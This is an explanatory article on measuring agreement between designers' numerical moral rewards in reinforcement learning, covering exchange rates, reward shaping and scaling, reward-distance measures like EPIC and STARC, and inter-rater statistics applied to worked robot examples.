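# Agreement Between Designers on Numerical Moral Rewards

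## What a moral reward is and what agreement between designers means

A moral reward is a positive or negative number that a designer assigns to an ethically significant outcome when training a program by reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, outcomes add to or subtract from a program's score, and training pushes the program towards behaviour that scores higher. Choosing the numbers is easy for a chess program, because the rules determine who has won, but harder when the program can hurt or deceive people.

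Suppose three engineers, Ana, Ben and Carol, are building a household robot that runs errands and answers questions. The robot might lie to someone in the family, break an heirloom vase or injure a child. Each engineer writes down a penalty for each act without seeing what the others wrote.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot tells a lie | −1 | −20 | −1 |
| The robot breaks the vase | −5 | −5 | −5 |
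| The robot injures a child | −1,000 | −1,000 | −50 |

Ana and Ben chose the same penalty for the injury. Ana and Carol ranked the three outcomes in the same order, while Ben thinks a lie is worse than a broken vase. Ben and Carol both treat one injury as equal to fifty lies, though they look furthest apart. So whether the three agree depends on what we compare, and which comparison matters depends on how the robot will use the numbers.

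### From reward to behaviour

The program that controls the robot is the agent. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings (where it stands, what is on the shelf), takes an action and arrives in a new state. An outcome is what has changed for better or worse, such as the vase being broken. The designers write a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a negative number is a penalty. They do not write the agent's policy, which the agent learns from these rewards by trial and error. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a policy as a mapping from states to actions that maximises the expected cumulative reward.

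Because the agent maximises cumulative reward, the effect of a penalty depends on what else earns points. Suppose the robot earns 2 points for each errand it finishes, and could finish one more today by falsely telling the parents that it has already checked the stove. An agent that learns well will learn to lie under Ana's penalty, which subtracts only 1 point, but not under Ben's larger one. Ana may never have meant that a lie is worth half an errand; she was thinking about how bad a lie is on its own. This mistake seems to be common. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts observed designing a reward function typically weighed how good each action was in each state, one at a time, although the learning algorithm optimises the sum.

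### Where designers write these numbers

Researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with how machines behave towards people, have run small experiments with such rewards for about a decade. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) is an early example. Its simulated robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. The robot earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for any other step, and there are sixteen babies in the way, five of them crying. The program compares the robot's choices with a record of human behaviour (here a synthetic one), so nobody directly sets a penalty for running over a baby. It adds a penalty where the robot favours an action that people almost never take, or a bonus where it neglects one that people nearly always take. Wu and Lin wanted to spare designers the work of listing every ethical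 situation and assigning it a reward. Their method still depends on the designer's judgment, because two constants fix how heavily the penalties and bonuses count. For their experiments, Wu and Lin reported the settings of those constants that performed best.

Other researchers write the moral numbers by hand. In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) considers a robot that carries a parcel over a narrow bridge, where it may knock somebody into dangerous water and where others may already be drowning. As an illustration, Dargasz offers a plausible reward function that gives +1 for delivering the parcel, −1 for pushing a person in and +1 once everyone in the water is safe. A robot that delivers its parcel and pushes one person in then scores a total of zero, the same as a robot that does nothing.

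One remedy is to keep the task reward and the moral reward apart and to join them only at the end, with a weight on the moral part:

total reward = task reward + *w* × moral reward

Dargasz describes a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for computing the smallest *w* at which every policy that is best overall is also best morally. With this method, the designer no longer decides how to trade parcels against people. The method doesn't affect trades within the moral part, where pushing one person in still cancels the rescue of everybody else.

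Research on self-driving cars probably contains the most hand-written penalties for serious harm. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten published reward functions in detail, partly by writing to the teams that had made them. The penalties for a collision included −1, −10, −50 and −100. One team used −1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5), where *v* is the speed in metres per second, which comes to −25,500 at 5 metres per second. Penalties still differ in later work. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) deducts 200 points for a crash, while *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) deducts 5.

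These different penalties don't show that the teams disagreed much about how bad crashes are, because the teams worked on different tasks and gave different rewards for everything else. Three of the ten used −10, but by Knox and colleagues' estimates a successful trip earned about 0.8 points in one of those three systems and about 1,225 in another, so the same −10 is a heavy penalty in the first and a tiny one in the second. Eight teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. A penalty tuned this way is not a record of how bad anyone thinks a crash is. The teams also couldn't have looked the figure up, because *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no safety standard that defines safety in a way a designer could turn into a reward.

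Developers also score a language model's answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria with numerical weights. Language models now draft reward functions for robots, too. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), most of these drafts are weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly adjust the weights. A person may then never write a number and only judge whether the resulting behaviour looks right.

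### Which is worse, and by how much

An ordinal judgment ranks two outcomes by which is worse, while a cardinal judgment is a number for how much worse. Ana and Carol make the same ordinal judgments about the lie, the vase and the child, but their cardinal judgments differ. An injury is as bad as 1,000 lies by Ana's numbers and 50 lies by Carol's. Each of these figures is an exchange rate, the number of instances of one outcome that a designer's numbers treat as equal to one instance of another.

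People are generally more at ease with the ordinal kind, and it would be convenient if that were enough. It is not, because an agent has to choose between risks. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give a worked example with a car. A safe trip is worth 10, leaving the car parked is worth 0, and a crash is worth −50. Now take a policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time. Its expected value is

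0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

which is more than 0, so the agent drives. Muslimani and colleagues suppose that a person would rather leave the car parked. Had the designer written −100 for the crash, the sum would have been −1 and the car would have stayed where it was. The designer who writes −50 and the designer who writes −100 rank the three outcomes identically, and a survey that asked them only for a ranking would report perfect agreement.

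### Agreeing and being right

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements of the same thing give the same result. Validity is the separate question of whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to. If five bathroom scales from the same faulty batch all show two kilograms too much, their readings are reliable but not valid.

Knox and colleagues found a case of this in the driving papers when they compared two trips under nine of the reward functions. In one trip, the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher, though one of the seven was for a racing video game, where this is more forgivable. In most of these, the reason is again that rewards are summed, so the points for speed or progress over half a trip add up to more than the penalty for crashing.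 Seven teams whose raw numbers have little in common therefore agreed in ranking the crash above staying parked, which hardly anyone would do if asked directly.

A number can be wrong because it fails to express what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a written reward only as evidence of the designer's real aim, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Such mistakes are common even when the aim is fixed. Muslimani and colleagues showed eleven practitioners an expert's ranking of twelve sample runs in a simple simulated world and asked them which of two reward functions fitted the ranking better. Without further help, the practitioners picked the function that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

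Or the number may express the designer's aim exactly, but the aim may be morally mistaken. Some philosophers would object that no number could be right. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that reasons such as promises and harms seem to differ in kind, while rewards can always be added together. Dargasz objects that a moral reward commits the designer to consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong. If these philosophers are correct, close agreement among designers would show only that the designers share a convention.

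Measuring agreement cannot settle that dispute, but it can provide some evidence against validity. If there is a correct exchange rate, and Ana says that an injury equals 1,000 lies while Carol says 50, at least one of them is wrong. If they both say 1,000, we still don't know whether 1,000 is correct.

People also do not always agree with themselves. Suppose that Carol, who wrote −50 for the injured child on Monday, writes −400 on Thursday. Her answer is now much closer to Ana's, although no one has persuaded either of them. A researcher who asks each designer only once will count Carol's wavering as disagreement between Carol and Ana. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to ask the same people at least twice. Wavering tends to average out if Carol answers several times, but a settled difference of opinion between her and Ana will remain, and someone has to decide what to do about it.

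### The question in exact form

How close are the numbers that several designers independently assign to the same outcomes on a scale whose unit and zero they all know?

Each condition in that sentence rules out a false answer. The designers must be scoring the same outcomes, because "injures a child" could mean a bruise or a fractured skull. If two engineers imagine different injuries, a difference between their numbers doesn't show that they disagree about either injury. Published driving rewards differ even in what they count. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many terms, such as tailgating and jerky steering, that some teams reward or penalise and others ignore.

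The designers must be independent because designers borrow from each other's work, and a match between a number and its copy is not evidence of agreement. For example, the team that set the reward for a crash at −200 noted that its reward function resembled one from an earlier paper.

A designer needs to know what one point represents (say, one finished errand), what counts as zero (say, a day on which nothing happens), and how the agent treats delay. Most systems multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step before it arrives. At a factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that lies a hundred steps ahead counts as about 366, and at 0.9 it counts as about 0.03. Both factors occur among the ten driving papers. Because the reward functions had no common scale, Knox and colleagues computed, for each one, how many kilometres a car would have to drive per crash before driving became as good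 as staying parked. Only two functions gave usable answers, 0.11 and 1.02 kilometres. These differ ninefold, but the two teams were solving different driving problems.

A few studies come close to meeting these conditions. For *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), fourteen robotics experts wrote reward functions for the same simplified driving tasks. The researchers counted how often the resulting cars collided, left the track or otherwise drove badly, because they wanted to improve the rewards, not to find out whether the experts' numbers matched. Booth and colleagues also watched many experts design rewards, but for a simulated creature that has to eat and drink, a task with no moral stakes. Muslimani and colleagues worked with one expert's preferences and left several experts to later research. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* judged the same robot videos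 but set no rewards. Their scores correlated at 0.83 (1 would be perfect) on whether the robot had done its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so in the way they expected. Two raters are very few, but it would not be surprising if people generally agreed less about how something should have happened than about what happened.

Most of the evidence comes from people who did something similar for other purposes. In studies of punishment, people assign a number to a wrong, which is nearly what Ana, Ben and Carol did, but no agent then maximises that number. Professionals in health and charity state explicit exchange rates between benefits, but they are mostly deciding which benefits to buy and seldom how heavily to penalise a harm. Annotators who rate the outputs of AI systems come closest in one respect, because their ratings are used to train a model. However, they usually rate a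 piece of text on a short fixed scale, and a scale from 1 to 5 cannot express Ana's view that an injury is a thousand times worse than a lie.

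## Which differences between two designers' numbers matter

Suppose three designers, A, B and C, set penalties for a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. Each considers four harms, ordered from least to most serious.

| Harm | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot insults someone | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| The robot lies to someone | −2 | −20 | −5 |
| The robot bruises someone | −5 | −50 | −50 |
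| The robot breaks someone's arm | −10 | −100 | −1,000 |

All three designers rank the harms in the same order. B's numbers are A's multiplied by ten, so A and B differ only in their unit, as centimetres and millimetres do. C's numbers have different ratios between harms. A broken arm is as bad as 2 bruises by A's and B's numbers, but as bad as 20 by C's.

This affects what the robot does when it has to choose between risks. Suppose the robot has to pass someone on a narrow staircase. Passing on the inside will certainly bruise them, while passing on the outside has a one in ten chance of breaking their arm and otherwise does no harm. The expected penalty for the outside is 1 point by A's numbers, 10 by B's and 100 by C's, and the penalty for the bruise is 5, 50 and 50. A robot trained on A's or B's numbers therefore passes on the outside, while one trained on C's passes on the inside and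 bruises the person.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest total, because every policy's total is multiplied by that number too. So we can't measure disagreement by subtracting one designer's numbers from another's. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two reward functions can be far apart by such a measure and rank all policies identically, or close together and rank them in opposite orders. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between A's list and B's is about 103. If we divide A's numbers by 100 and compare the result with a copy that has plus signs in place of the minus signs, the distance is only 0.23, though one robot will avoid hurting people and the other will go out of its way to hurt them.

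Adding the same number to the reward for every step is harmless if all episodes (complete runs of the task) have the same length. Over ten steps, a bonus of 1 per step adds 10 to every policy's total. It is also harmless if the task never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1, because a bonus of *c* per step then adds *c* / (1 − γ) to every policy's total.

It matters if the agent can finish early or take longer than necessary. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel in three ways. It can lie to the receptionist and arrive in 4 steps, sign in and wait its turn and arrive in 10, or wander the corridors for 30 steps and bruise someone on the way. The table shows the score for each under A's penalties, leaving out the reward for delivery because all three earn it.

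| Way of delivering | Steps | A's penalties | With −1 per step | With +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to the receptionist | 4 | −2 | −6 | 2 |
| Sign in and wait | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Wander and bruise someone | 30 | −5 | −35 | 25 |

Under designer A's penalties for lies and bruises alone, signing in is best. If we keep those penalties and subtract 1 point per step, the robot lies, because lying loses 2 points but avoids losing 6. If we keep them and add 1 point per step instead, the robot wanders, because the 20 extra steps add more points than the bruise takes away.

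This happens in experiments. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports on agents that learn a reward function from demonstrations. When all the rewards were positive, the agents failed every task and kept each episode going until the time limit. When all were negative, they did well if finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. If there were other ways, they ended episodes sooner and succeeded less often than agents with neutral rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same problem in reward functions written by language models, because a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes.

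Designers also add points for things that are not goals in themselves, to help the agent learn faster. This practice, called reward shaping, can also change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the conditions under which it does not. In lecture slides on that paper, Klassen (2016) quotes a case that went wrong, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

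The remedy is to take the points back when the agent loses the ground it gained. Ng, Harada and Russell give every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), which can be any number, and add the following amount to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*:

F(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose that γ is 1 and that the potential is 3 points for each metre of progress towards the goal. A metre forward earns 3 points and a metre back loses 3, so a full circle earns nothing. Over an episode of *n* steps the potentials in between cancel, and the shaping contributes only

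γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero, and the second is the same whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), the shaping term for the last state can change the best policy when episodes end in states with different potentials. If our robot can end its day at the customer's door, with a potential of 9, or at its charging station, with a potential of 0, the shaping adds up to 9 points for ending at the door. Giving every final state a potential of zero solves this.

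A number in a reward function may be shaping, which is a hint to the learner rather than a judgment about right and wrong. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed used shaping. One team penalised changing lanes, though presumably not because they thought it was wrong. The penalty could do harm, because it discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

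So far we have asked only whether the best policy stays the same. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, argue that this test is too coarse. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, two designers may both want the agent to reach the goal but disagree about whether walking into the fire is worse than never moving. Trained agents are rarely perfect, so it is safer to ask whether two reward functions rank all policies the same way, including the bad ones.

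Skalse and colleagues rely on a theorem that gives the exact conditions under which two reward functions give a robot the same incentives. The functions may differ by potential shaping, by a positive multiplier, and in how they vary an action's reward across its possible results, as long as the average reward is the same. Suppose that a shove breaks an arm one time in ten. One designer deducts 10 points for each broken arm, and another deducts 1 point for each shove, whether or not anything breaks. The average penalty for a shove is 1 point either way, so the robot has the same incentive, even though the designers seem to disagree about whether bad luck makes an act worse. This is true only if the odds of a break stay the same. In a hospital where half of all shoves break an arm, the first designer's average penalty is 5 points and the second's is still 1 point.

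### Why exchange rates need a zero

We can't say that one harm is twice as bad as another unless we know what counts as no harm. Similarly, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on that scale is just where water freezes. Suppose designer A subtracts 10 from every outcome, including a day on which nothing happens. The penalties become −11, −12, −15 and −20, and a broken arm now looks only a third worse than a bruise. But the robot will behave as before if each episode ends in exactly one of these outcomes.

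The shift doesn't change the gaps between outcomes. A broken arm is still 10 points below nothing happening, and a bruise is still 5 points below it, so the exchange rate is still 2 if we measure both harms from "nothing happens". The simplest approach is to set "nothing happens" to zero before calculating any ratio.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out the theory behind this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. If a person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, we can represent those preferences with a number for each outcome, but the zero and the unit of the numbers are arbitrary. For rewards that an agent adds up step by step, only the unit is arbitrary, provided the preferences also meet a condition about timing and the history in which nothing has happened yet has a value of zero.

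Bowling and colleagues also show how to express how much worse one outcome is than another without naming a number. If designer C really thinks a broken arm is 20 times as bad as a bruise, C should be indifferent between a certain bruise and a one-in-twenty chance of a broken arm. Designer A should be indifferent when the chance is one in two. Asking designers about such gambles is a good way to check whether they mean what they wrote. The check won't work for a designer who has no view on some of the pairs, and one of the four conditions is that people have a view on every pair. Bowling and colleagues mention the objection that we may be unable to compare some virtues, such as justice and mercy.

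The zero point can also be lost when a program learns a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step changes their totals equally, so the program can't infer the constant from the choices. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that the usual method, which assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total, may not recover an equivalent reward function when episodes vary in length. One solution, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), is to treat a finished episode as if it continued for ever with a reward of 0 at each step, so that zero means the agent has stopped.

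### The price of a harm in parcels

B's tenfold scale matters only when the robot is also rewarded for its work and all three designers have to use the same figure for that reward. Suppose the company sets the reward for a delivery at 8 points, and on some days the robot can deliver its parcel only by committing one of the four harms. The table shows what the robot would score.

| Harm needed to deliver | A | B | C |
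|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 7 | −2 | 7 |
| Lie | 6 | −12 | 3 |
| Bruise | 3 | −42 | −42 |
| Broken arm | −2 | −92 | −992 |

Staying put scores 0. A's robot will therefore insult, lie to or bruise someone for the sake of a parcel, C's will insult or lie, and B's will do none of these. A's and B's robots differ the most, even though the two designers' moral numbers differ only in unit.

Multiplying by ten is harmless only when it applies to the whole reward function. Here it applies to the harms but not the parcels, so it changes their relative weight. A parcel is worth four lies by A's numbers and two-fifths of a lie by B's. How large the penalty for a lie should be relative to the reward for a delivery is a moral question, even if the designer thinks of it as a matter of scale. The same is true of the penalty of 1 point per step. It made A's robot lie to the receptionist, but with B's penalties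 lying would score −24 and signing in −10, so the robot would sign in.

The method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which computes a weight *w* for the moral part, would remove the difference between A and B. In this example *w* is just above 8 for A's numbers and just above 0.8 for B's, so the two robots get the same penalties. But the method does this by ensuring that no parcel is worth even an insult, and A may well think that some parcels are.

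I suspect that designers find the rate between harms and ordinary work harder to judge than the rates among harms, because harms and ordinary work seem to have so little in common. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper on how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure" on even small damage, such as "scuffing a wall". Knox and colleagues nevertheless proposed money as the unit in their study of driving rewards, which would at least give different teams a common unit.

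### EPIC, a distance that ignores harmless differences

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are without training an agent on either. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, gives a distance between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 if the functions differ only by potential shaping and a positive multiplier. (In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, adding a constant is a special case of shaping.)

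The calculation begins by removing the shaping. It replaces each reward R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) with

R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + average of [γR(*s*′, *u*, *x*′) − R(*s*, *u*, *x*′) − γR(*x*, *u*, *x*′)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are random states and *u* is a random action, drawn from distributions that the researcher chooses. If a designer has given state *s* a high potential, every move out of *s* earns less by that amount, including the move we are scoring. Subtracting the average reward for moves out of *s* cancels this effect. Adding the average reward for moves out of *s*′ cancels the effect of *s*′'s potential, and the last term removes any constant.

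EPIC then compares the two corrected functions over a collection of moves, the coverage distribution, which the researcher also chooses. The comparison uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which is 1 if the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if they lie on a falling line. Changing the unit does not affect ρ, so B's factor of ten drops out. The distance is

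D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

To apply this to A, B and C, suppose every step ends in one of five outcomes (the four harms, or no harm), the reward depends only on the outcome, and the researcher makes all five outcomes equally common throughout. Removing the shaping then subtracts each designer's average from that designer's numbers. The distance between A and B is 0. Between A and C, ρ is about 0.91 and the distance is about 0.22.

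It is hard to tell from the number alone whether 0.22 is a lot. Gleave and colleagues proved that if we train an agent on one reward function and judge it by another, the loss is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the rewards we judge by, and K is at least 1 and grows as the coverage distribution gets less like what the trained agents do. In our example, with γ at 0.99 and K at its minimum of 1, the formula guarantees that a robot trained on C's numbers costs A no more than about 1,770 points. But a robot that broke an arm at every step for ever would cost A only 1,000. The guarantee is useful only for much smaller distances.

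EPIC can still reveal differences that watching the trained agents would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions for a 3-by-3 grid with a cliff. Both lead to the same best route if the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. If the floor is slippery, the best policy under one of them accepts a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a fall, which carries a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27, but anyone who tested the agents only on a dry floor could conclude that the functions were equivalent.

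The distance depends on which coverage distribution we choose, and this is a serious weakness for moral rewards because the worst harms are usually rare. If the collection of moves contains no broken arms, C's penalty for one has no effect on the distance, whether it is 1,000 or a million. In our example, leaving out the broken arm reduces the distance between A and C from 0.22 to 0.15.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to expose this weakness. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot in a maze, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 when measured over an expert's runs, which rarely go near that spot, and 0.40 when measured over a mixture of expert and random runs. The larger figure better reflected how training on Mirage turned out, because agents trained on Mirage scored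 −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward itself.

EPIC's averages include impossible moves, such as crossing a building in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced a variant, DARD, that uses more realistic moves by taking account of how the environment works, though Skalse and colleagues showed that impossible moves can still affect it. Researchers may also have data on only a few moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 by 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, although an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square makes fewer than 400 of them. Their measure, SRRD, adds further averages to the correction so that missing moves distort it less.

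Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC can give a positive distance for two functions that rank every policy alike. This happens with the two designers who penalised shoves and broken arms, because EPIC ignores the odds that make their penalties equivalent. Skalse and colleagues propose a family of measures, STARC, in which the distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies alike in a given environment. They tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between the distance and the loss from optimising the wrong function was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a version of STARC.

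STARC is harder to compute, however, because it needs estimates of the long-run value of each state. Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that these can take about as much computation as training an agent, which such measures were meant to avoid. STARC estimates can also be noisy. In a simulated arm-reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between two functions whose true distance is 0. The measure still ranked the four functions they compared with the original in the expected order.

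Muslimani and colleagues compare rankings instead of numbers. Their coefficient measures how often two reward functions, or a person and a reward function, agree on which of two prospects is better. It too is unaffected by shaping and by a change of unit. On the four harms alone, it would show perfect agreement among A, B and C. It can distinguish C from the others only if the list includes a gamble such as the one on the staircase, where C ranks a one-in-ten chance of a broken arm below a guaranteed bruise, and A and B rank it above.

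## How agreement is measured

Designers A, B and C from the office robot example rank four harms in the same order, but a broken arm is as bad as 10 insults by A's numbers and 1,000 by C's. Statisticians have several measures of agreement, which give values from 0.07 to 1 for these twelve penalties because each counts different things as disagreement.

### What goes into one penalty

A standard model treats a rating as a sum:

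rating = overall average + outcome effect + designer effect + designer-by-outcome effect + error

The outcome effect is how much worse than average the designers as a group consider this harm. The designer effect is a level difference, meaning that this designer's numbers are higher or lower than other people's overall. The designer-by-outcome effect is a pattern difference, meaning that the designer is unusually severe about this harm even after accounting for their general severity. The error is whatever would change if the designer answered again, so it includes occasion differences.

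The model adds its parts together, but B's numbers are ten *times* A's. B's penalty exceeds A's by 9 points for an insult and by 90 for a broken arm, so no single designer effect can turn A's list into B's. Logarithms solve this, because they turn multiplication into addition. These are the base-10 logarithms of the penalties, without the minus signs:

| Harm | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0 | 1 | 0 |
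| Lie | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Bruise | 0.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Broken arm | 1 | 2 | 3 |

B's column is now A's plus 1 throughout, which is a pure level difference. C's 3 for a broken arm breaks down as

3 = 1.12 + 0.88 + 0.23 + 0.77

Here 1.12 is the average of all twelve numbers, 0.88 is the extra badness of broken arms, and 0.23 is C's general severity. The remaining 0.77 means that C's penalty is about six times what we would predict from the harm and the designer separately.

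Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, a book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, divide disagreement among professionals in much the same way. Suppose two judges sentence the same ten offenders. One judge may be tougher on average, which is level noise. A judge may be harsher on a day when she is tired, which is occasion noise. And the two may rank the offenders differently, perhaps because one of them is especially hard on repeat offenders. This is pattern noise, and Sibony and Sunstein think it is often the largest of the three. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiotherapy, gives the formula for the total:

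system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The formula counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so its second term covers both pattern differences and occasion differences.

The word "noise" implies that the judgments ought to be identical. That is reasonable for two judges applying the same law, but less obviously reasonable for moral rewards. Sibony and Sunstein trace pattern noise to people's values, preferences and tastes, and C may have thought harder about injuries than A has. We can measure a pattern difference without deciding whether it is a mistake.

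Researchers also compute pattern noise in different ways. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) proposed a formula that measures how much the spread of people's answers varies between questions. If people disagreed equally about every question, this formula would give a pattern noise of zero.

### Estimating the parts

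Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the variance of the ratings. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain it with exams, where a student's mark may depend on the examiner, the patient and the case. Each such source of error is a facet. With moral rewards, we measure outcomes, and the facets are designers and occasions. A G study estimates the variance from each source (the variance components), and a D study uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different set-up would be, such as one with more designers.

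Suppose *k* designers each score *n* outcomes once. The calculation starts from three mean squares:

- MS(outcomes) is *k* times the variance of the outcomes' averages.
- MS(designers) is *n* times the variance of the designers' averages.
- MS(rest) is the sum of the squared leftovers, such as C's 0.77, divided by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1).

The variance components are then

V(outcomes) = (MS(outcomes) − MS(rest)) / *k*

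V(designers) = (MS(designers) − MS(rest)) / *n*

V(rest) = MS(rest)

The subtraction corrects for the small differences that chance would produce between the harms' averages even if all the harms were equally bad. For the table of logarithms, the mean squares for harms, designers and everything else are 1.58, 1.16 and 0.25, and the corresponding components are 0.44, 0.23 and 0.25. So about 48 per cent of the variance comes from the harms, 25 per cent from level differences between the designers, and 27 per cent from everything else.

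The rest is a mixture of pattern differences and error. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* that nobody can separate the two when each rater has scored each item only once.

As with Carol's changing penalty for the injured child, the remedy is to ask each designer at least twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their answers. Suppose A, B and C each answer more than once, and a designer's answers for the same harm vary around that designer's own average with a variance of 0.10. Then occasion differences account for 0.10 of the 0.25, and pattern differences account for the remaining 0.15. If the variance had been 0.25, we would have no evidence of lasting pattern differences between the designers.

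Each designer should score the whole list both times. A tired designer may score everything more harshly in one session, and we can detect that only if both lists are complete. All the designers should also score the same outcomes, which Tavakol and Brennan call a crossed design. If each designer scores a different set, the design is nested, and we can't tell whether low scores come from a harsh designer or from more severe harms. The published driving rewards have this problem.

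A level difference can be hard to interpret even when the estimate is good. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes that a person who gives high scores to every voice may really find voices more attractive, or may just use the scale differently. The study therefore counted only the rater-by-voice part as personal taste. B's numbers are ambiguous in the same way until we know what a delivered parcel is worth on B's scale.

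### Four measures of agreement

Kendall's W measures agreement about order. Each designer's numbers become ranks from 1 to *n*, and we add up the *k* ranks that each outcome received. If S is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average, then

W = 12S / (*k*²(*n*³ − *n*))

The ranks from A, B and C add up to 3, 6, 9 and 12 for the four harms. The average total is 7.5, S is 45, and W is 540/540 = 1, which is perfect agreement. W approaches 0 when there are many designers and their rankings are unrelated, but with only three designers, random rankings give a W of 1/3 on average.

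The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures agreement about size. It is the share of the variance that comes from the outcomes, and it has two common forms. The consistency form leaves out level differences:

ICC(consistency) = V(outcomes) / (V(outcomes) + V(rest))

The absolute-agreement form counts them as disagreement:

ICC(agreement) = V(outcomes) / (V(outcomes) + V(designers) + V(rest))

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement we observe with the disagreement we would expect by chance:

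α = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected)

For penalties, D(observed) is the average squared difference between two designers' numbers for the same harm. D(expected) is the average squared difference between any two numbers in the table, whichever harms and designers they come from. Alpha is 1 if all the designers give identical numbers for each harm, 0 if their numbers for the same harm are as far apart as numbers picked at random from the table, and negative if they are further apart than that.

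According to Krippendorff's guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers. Researchers can also replace the squared difference with another distance, and *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for the programming language R, includes distances for categories, ranks and ratios. Alpha for ranks differs from W because it ranks all the designers' numbers together, so B's −10 for an insult ties with A's −10 for a broken arm.

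Cohen's kappa is a similar measure for two people who sort items into categories, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of items on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance.

### The results for A, B and C

| Measure | Penalties as written | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 1 | 1 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.08 | 0.64 |
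| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.07 | 0.38 |

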